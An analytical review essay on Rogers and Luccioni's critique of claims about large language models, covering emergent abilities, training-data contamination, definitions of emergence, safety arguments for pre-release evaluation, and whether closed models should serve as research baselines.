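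Berti and colleagues also object to counting wrong digits. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use the metric to measure arithmetic ability, but Schaeffer and colleagues needed it only to show that the models' outputs were improving gradually. TechTalks' *Are the emergent abilities of LLMs like GPT-4 a mirage?* (2023) noted at the time that they had not claimed LLMs cannot have emergent abilities. Rogers and Luccioni likewise wrote only that sharp increases "may be" artefacts. The later evidence is compatible with both positions, but it counts against dismissing every jump as a measurement artefact.

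### Abilities that nobody trained for

The remaining idea is that an emergent property is one that nobody explicitly trained the model for. Rogers and Luccioni say this could mean either that the model saw no training data for the property, or that it did but the developers were unaware of it.

Rogers and Luccioni are dismissive of the reading in which a property counts as emergent if developers were unaware that the training data covered it. Under that reading, LLM training becomes "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web." For example, ChatGPT can produce plausible (and often illegal) chess moves, but the web has many chess transcripts.

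The no-exposure reading would be much more interesting, but Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody has shown such a case. Doing so would require establishing that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the output. Outsiders cannot do this without the data, and even for models with public data, no method existed in 2024 for working out how much and what kind of evidence a given output needs.

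Rogers (2025), in *Part 2. Facts on LLMs*, illustrated the problem with translation into French. Would the ability be emergent if the training data contained no parallel texts, no word lists, or no French at all? A model trained without any French could hardly translate into it, so the strictest version of the standard is impossible to meet. It seems more useful to ask how far an output goes beyond the closest material in the data, which is a matter of degree.

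Lu and colleagues (2023) concluded that nearly all supposed emergent abilities came from in-context learning. They tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Berti and colleagues report that, without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks, one on memorised facts about Hinduism and the other on grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues also concluded that instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and suitable responses) mainly helps models to use in-context learning. Berti and colleagues doubt that this explanation applies to newer models, which do far better on mathematics and science. The explanation also leaves open where in-context learning comes from. Rogers and Luccioni cite Chan and colleagues (2022), whose results suggest that it arises only when the training sequences are similar in structure to the test sequences,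 again pointing to the training data as the source.

### Tracing outputs to training data

Tools for checking a model's output against its training data have improved since the paper appeared. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match a model's output word for word. It helps spot copying, but it misses paraphrases, and a match does not prove that the model relied on that passage.

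*Soft contamination* (2026) goes further and searches the training data of Olmo 3 for passages that match test items in meaning, even if the wording differs. It found them for 76% of the test items from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, and for every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. In controlled experiments, training on such duplicates raised scores by up to 22 percentage points.

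These results support one of Rogers and Luccioni's more sceptical arguments. They doubt that a newly written test is necessarily new to a model, since it may closely resemble something in the training data. That data may include material that was never public. They note that OpenAI could have trained on the trickiest test cases that thousands of researchers had submitted to its models. Their main example is a 2023 study by Bubeck and colleagues, who wrote new test cases, checked them against the web and concluded that GPT-4 had a very advanced understanding of other people's beliefs. At least two later studies concluded the opposite.

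Unsolved problems avoid much of this difficulty. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's LLM. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code compiles, the proof is valid, and it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

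The proof was not in Claude's training data, but much of what went into it was already in the literature. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists the published results that the proof uses. Alpöge also guided the approach part of the way, so some of the ideas may have come from a person.

The proof therefore shows that an LLM can contribute to something new, and that Rogers and Luccioni's doubt about new tests does not apply to every test. It is much weaker evidence of emergence. If emergence means an ability that appears without exposure in training, the proof does not fit, because Claude had trained on a great deal of mathematics. It also does not fit if emergence means an ability the developers were unaware they were training, because they deliberately train models to reason mathematically. And one proof cannot show whether the ability appeared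 suddenly, or at what model size.

It is probably best called generalisation, meaning success on problems that differ from those in training. In the 2025 lecture, Rogers reported a survey of 220 researchers and PhD students in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. Most associated emergence with generalisation, and most did not believe that LLMs have emergent properties. If the two majorities were largely the same people, many respondents must have doubted that LLMs generalise in the relevant sense.

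The survey is only a rough guide to opinion. Rogers's slides give the two main findings without percentages and do not explain how Rogers recruited the respondents. Rogers (2023), in *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties*, began a talk with a live poll of the audience. If some of the 220 respondents answered at similar talks, they had chosen to hear a known sceptic on the subject. The results also date from 2024, so they cannot reflect what models have done since.

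### Emergence in complex systems

Scientists who study complex systems used the word "emergent" long before LLMs existed. Rogers and Luccioni borrow the example of a tornado, which consists of dust and debris but can be understood without particle physics. They accept that LLMs are emergent in this sense, because nobody can yet explain what a model has encoded by looking at its weights. But they add that the same is true of a small network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

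Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite Rogers and Luccioni for a similar analysis of the LLM literature and propose a stricter standard. They think a property is emergent when a simpler, higher-level description predicts the system's behaviour so well that one can ignore the details. For example, an engineer can use bulk quantities such as pressure to predict how water flows, without tracking each molecule. To show that an LLM has an emergent ability, researchers would have to find a comparable simplification inside the network, which a test score could not show even if it rose abruptly.

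This is nearly the reverse of Rogers and Luccioni's reasoning. In their account, LLMs count as emergent because nobody can explain them, so better explanations would make the emergence go away. Krakauer and colleagues call something emergent only if they can explain it, which seems better because a model's properties should not depend on how much researchers know.

One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a Transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. Another study described this representation as a large bag of heuristics, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in LLMs is provocative but incomplete. They also criticised an earlier version of Berti and colleagues' survey for missing this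 older idea of emergence. The current version adopts their standard and notes that most of Wei and colleagues' 137 abilities remain untested against it.

A dispute in 2025 partly concerned another meaning of "emergent". Flint Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired LLM agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name. Whole populations settled on a shared name. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models recognised the game and reproduced what they had learned about it in pretraining.

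In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) countered that every model they queried identified the game as one against a single partner. If each agent had stuck with its first successful name, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would not have agreed on one. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established name, which is hard to explain if the models were following a memorized script.

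Flint Ashery and colleagues use "emergent" to mean that coordination across a group arises from local interactions without central direction. That can be true even if every agent learned from its training data how to coordinate with a partner. Barrie and Törnberg's evidence that the models recognised the game is therefore compatible with this kind of emergence, though it would count against the claim that the agents had no relevant training.

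### Emergence in arguments about AI safety

Safety researchers care about emergence because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. Anderljung and colleagues relied on this concern in their 2023 case for regulating frontier models, arguing that if developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, they should assess it for dangerous capabilities before release.

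In the talk abstract *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Rogers objects to the popular story that LLMs have emergent properties, sometimes dangerous enough to threaten humanity. Rogers argues that nobody has established that such properties exist, if emergence means generalisation beyond the training data. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* concluded, more reassuringly, from Schaeffer and colleagues' work that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable.

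But the case for precaution holds as long as developers don't know what their model can do, even if the model has no emergent properties in Rogers's sense. Rogers and Luccioni treat this reading of emergence, as properties the developers didn't know about, as trivial. Discovering that the web contains chess games is harmless, but it would be dangerous to discover only after release that it also contained enough to teach a model how to make a weapon, even though the model had merely learned from its data.

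The case also does not depend on sharp jumps in the underlying ability. Anderljung and colleagues argue that strict metrics are the ones that matter for real tasks, and this applies to many kinds of harm. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. By the same arithmetic as before, a model that completes each step 80% of the time would succeed in about 11% of attempts, and one that completes each step 99% of the time would succeed in about 90%. Smooth improvement on each step could therefore still make attacks much more likely to succeed.

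Smooth improvement is reassuring only if someone measures it on the right task and can predict when it will become dangerous. Researchers have made some progress on this since Wei's post. Berti and colleagues describe several forecasting methods, including ones that predict task performance from loss, but models with the same loss can still differ greatly in ability.

This does not justify every precaution. If forecasts became reliable, developers could wait for specific warning signs instead of restricting models because of what they might do. Schaeffer and colleagues' work helps by suggesting what to measure. An evaluator who scores each step of an attack separately may detect the danger several models earlier than one who records only whether the whole attack worked.

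## What should researchers do differently, and have they?

Rogers and Luccioni make five recommendations. The most contentious is that researchers should stop using closed models as baselines, that is, as the systems they compare their own results against. The case for this is good when researchers are trying to explain why one model does better than another, but much weaker when they only want to know what AI can do.

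### Do loose claims harm the field?

Rogers and Luccioni argue that the five claims contribute to four trends. Research becomes more uniform, because if LLMs are so good, there seems little reason to try other approaches. Most university labs struggle to train models or reproduce results because of the cost, which one estimate put at over $100 million for GPT-4. Industry gains influence over what people study, and one analysis found that its presence in NLP publications had grown by 180%. Results also become harder to reproduce, because a company can change or withdraw a model after a paper has reported on it.

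The evidence Rogers and Luccioni cite mostly shows that these trends exist, but does not show that loose claims cause them. Training a large model would be expensive for a university whether or not anyone called LLMs robust, and they note that machine learning had problems with reproducibility before LLMs. LLMs also became popular partly because they work well, so research would probably have concentrated on them even if every paper had been carefully worded.

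The causal story is most plausible for uniformity. In a blog post, *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Rogers (2023) described how a fashion can sustain itself. Researchers include whichever model everyone is talking about because they expect reviewers to want it, and the more papers include it, the more reviewers treat it as compulsory. Rogers cites a survey in which NLP researchers' own views on priorities such as benchmarks and scale differed from what they thought their colleagues believed. Researchers may therefore go along with a fashion that many of them privately doubt. But this could happen regardless of what anyone claimed about robustness or emergence. Better evidence would be, for example, a finding that reviewers who believe scale is all you need give lower scores to papers on other methods.

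Rogers and Luccioni refer briefly to narratives "shaped by business interests." A company gains if customers believe its model is robust and useful for everything. That claim is more persuasive in an academic paper, because readers assume that the author has nothing to sell. In the 2023 post, Rogers writes that companies are free to keep their methods secret, but that they give up the role of scientific researchers if they do.

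A company's commercial interest in a claim is a reason to check the evidence before repeating it, but doesn't make the claim false. For example, OpenAI benefits if people believe that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, and GPT-4 very probably did pass.

### What the paper recommends

Rogers and Luccioni want a diversity of approaches, not an end to research on LLMs. They suggest that conferences could help by making sure unfashionable papers get fair reviews, for instance by giving niche topics priority when assigning reviewers.

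They also want authors to define vague terms. "A Transformer-based autoregressive language model with 200 billion parameters" tells readers much more than "LLM" does ("autoregressive" means that the model generates text one token at a time). The same standard can apply to whole claims. Suppose a paper says:

> LLMs are robust and achieve state-of-the-art results in classifying contract clauses.

A version that met Rogers and Luccioni's standard might read as follows. This is only an illustration, and the study and its numbers are invented:

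> Model A is an open-weight Transformer with 70 billion parameters. With eight examples in the prompt, it correctly classified 81% of 1,200 clauses from US contracts. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 5,000 similar clauses scored 84%. Model A scored between 74% and 83% when we reworded the prompt in five ways, and 69% on British contracts. We found 2% of the test clauses in its public training data, and removing them made no measurable difference.

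This version is much longer and less exciting, and it shows that the original was misleading. The fine-tuned model did better, and Model A lost 12 points on contracts from another country. A reader might still be impressed that Model A scored 81% with only eight examples.

The recommendation to control for confounds when studying how LLMs work is harder to follow. It means varying one factor at a time, as Patel and Han did with datasets and training recipes, which was feasible because their models were tiny. Almost no university could pay for such experiments at the scale of current commercial models, so the organisations best placed to run them are the companies whose influence worries Rogers and Luccioni.

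The remaining recommendation is to build evaluations that measure the abilities they are named for. Rogers and Luccioni complain that developers of large benchmarks start from the available data instead of first defining the ability they want to test. They would prefer tests of specific kinds of language processing, along with more incentives to reproduce results and publish negative ones. The tools that now trace outputs to training data help, as does the ICML 2026 proposal to match state-of-the-art claims to the evidence.

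Comparisons between models and people have similar problems. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* reviewed 113 studies of human performance that researchers had used to judge AI models. It concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure how models and people differ, although people often claim that models are "super-human".

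### Closed models as baselines

In the 2023 post, published about a month after GPT-4's release, Rogers proposed that reviewers should not treat a model as a "requisite baseline" if it is "not open and reasonably reproducible". A model is open if people can download it, run it offline and share it even after its developer withdraws it, and if the developer documents the training data for each version. It is reasonably reproducible if the developer has published enough for others to train nearly the same model. The multilingual model BLOOM qualifies, even though reproducing it would take a supercomputer.

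By this definition, an open-weight model with undisclosed training data is closed. But the rule only stops reviewers from demanding a comparison, and authors can still include one. The 2024 paper is less strict about openness, treating it as a matter of degree, and recommends that researchers use the most transparent models available. It is stricter about baselines, advising authors not to use closed models as baselines at all.

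Rogers and Luccioni give four reasons:

- The closed model may have trained on the benchmark, which would inflate its score and make it look unbeatable.
- Comparisons with a black box make it seem normal to compare unlike things.
- Other researchers may be unable to reproduce the result.
- Academics who test commercial models do free work for the company and pay for the privilege, often out of public grants. One US researcher told Rogers and Luccioni of a lab that capped its spending on OpenAI's models at $10,000 a month.

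The second reason seems the most important. Suppose a student modifies the Transformer design and beats GPT-4 on some task. The student cannot conclude that the modification explains the better result, because GPT-4 may already include something similar or may have been trained on less suitable data. Losing to GPT-4 would be just as hard to interpret. The fourth reason is about fairness and does not affect whether a result is true. Open models also cost money to run, though some organisations offer cheap or free access.

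Rogers also argued that testing a closed model can spoil the test. If even one researcher sends benchmark questions to a company that trains on user data, the company's next model may do well because it was trained on them. OpenAI stopped training by default on data sent through its API in March 2023, but it could still use whatever researchers had sent before then. Similarly, a company can respond to a report of biased outputs by patching those particular outputs without removing the model's underlying stereotypes. Rogers suggested that ethics researchers still study commercial models' effects on users and document real harms.

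Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, are more precise about which uses are a problem. They start from three limitations of closed models. One is that a model can change while its name stays the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, each had two versions dated three months apart in 2023, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between versions of the same model. Another is that users see the output of a whole product, which may include hidden instructions, filters and web search, so they cannot tell what the LLM itself contributed.

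The third limitation is that a chat interface returns only text, while many tests need the probabilities the model assigns to words. In one such test, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. Researchers want to know whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", which would suggest some grasp of what is physically possible, but they can't determine this from its top answer alone.

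Michaelov and colleagues reach these conclusions about what each kind of model is good for:

| Purpose | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model or comparing several | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
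| Explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes |

"Only in principle" means that the company would first have to remove the obstacles, for instance by guaranteeing lasting access to fixed versions of its models. As far as Michaelov and colleagues knew, no company did this. Even open weights are not always enough, because studying how training data affect behaviour requires the data too.

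Rogers and Luccioni also accept closed models when the product itself is the subject, as in research on how chatbots affect people or what harm they do. They allow audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A study of the chatbot a bank uses may serve the bank's customers better than a more reproducible study of a different one.

### If the strongest models are closed

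Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is not usually a good reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders cannot reliably compare closed models with others. They are responding to an objection many researchers will raise, that the strongest models are closed and so avoiding them means studying outdated technology.

This reply is too strong. Establishing a small difference between two models takes careful controls, but a large difference can be obvious without them. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude without needing to know anything about the model. Michaelov and colleagues themselves accept closed models as collaborators on mathematical proofs that people can check. Anyone who wants to know what AI can now do in mathematics has to look at the most capable systems.

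The objection is much weaker when researchers want to know why models behave as they do. To find out how training data affect a model's arithmetic, they need a model whose training data they can see, even if a stronger one exists. But they risk generalising too far. One model's success at a task shows that LLMs can do it, but an open model's failure doesn't show that they can't, because a stronger closed model may succeed. Researchers who follow Rogers and Luccioni's advice should therefore limit negative findings to the models they tested.

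Companies could also give selected outsiders access to private information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, Luccioni's employer when the position paper came out. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

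The limits of this approach were clear within weeks. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This is considerably better than relying on the company's word, but Claude is still not a suitable baseline, because researchers elsewhere cannot repeat the work.

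### Have research habits changed?

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major NLP conferences, has adopted something close to Rogers's 2023 rule by advising reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on closed models, and cite surveys showing that use of these models is common and in many cases growing.

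*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) looks at research habits more broadly, auditing over 2,000 highly cited papers from 2020 to 2024 that referred to the GPT-3 paper or the GPT-4 report. De Wynter used GPT-4o to label features such as statistical tests and claims of emergence, though it also frequently inserted unrelated text about downloading the film *The Nun II* from Reddit. Manual checks, usually of 100 papers per feature, found the labels 92% accurate on average, but only 83% for emergence claims and 74% for whether authors had open-sourced their work.

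In the audit, 57% of papers claimed state-of-the-art results. Only about a quarter of these included statistical tests, a lower share than among papers that made no such claim. The figures for reproducibility were better. Where the question applied, 73% of papers stated which version of a model they had used and 68% had open-sourced their work, though the labelling errors make the second figure shaky.

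Between 2023 and 2024, claims of emergence became less common among the papers claiming state-of-the-art results, which Rogers and Luccioni would presumably welcome. But statistical tests and open-sourcing also declined. The audit is inconsistent about claims that models can reason. The main text reports that they rose by 15%, but an appendix lists them among the features that declined. Papers that made this claim often used LLMs rather than people as evaluators, while papers that denied it typically used only human evaluators.

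The audit can't show whether Rogers and Luccioni changed anything, because it covers papers up to 10 June 2024, about six weeks before they presented theirs in Vienna. De Wynter tried to follow up a year later, but the search tools could no longer query Google Scholar.

In the audit, the share of papers with a limitations section rose by 40% from 2021 to 2022, when conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) began to require one, and later held steady. Rogers co-wrote the checklist that de Wynter cites for this requirement. A rule that reviewers enforce probably does more than a position paper that asks authors to be careful, although a required section can still be perfunctory.

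Later researchers have mostly used particular parts of Rogers and Luccioni's paper. Krakauer and colleagues cited its analysis of emergence. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) cited its definition of an LLM, but Rogers co-wrote that paper, so the citation is not independent evidence of influence. Some of the best opposing arguments come from people writing about a single claim, such as Wei on emergence and Pachocki on pretraining.

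Højer and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, and their results are relevant to the wider debate about AI hype. 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be. More than 80% considered generalisation, adaptability and reasoning relevant to intelligence, and for each of these qualities, over half thought current systems lacked it. Only 16% said creating intelligent technology was one of their research goals, and they were more likely to call current systems intelligent.

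If most researchers were this sceptical, hype in the literature cannot simply reflect what researchers believe. It may come from a confident minority, or from authors who write what they think reviewers want, as Rogers suggested in 2023. But the respondents were volunteers, mostly academics in Europe and North America, and people with strong views on intelligence may have been more likely to reply. They were also judging systems from early 2025 or earlier, and some may well have changed their minds since.
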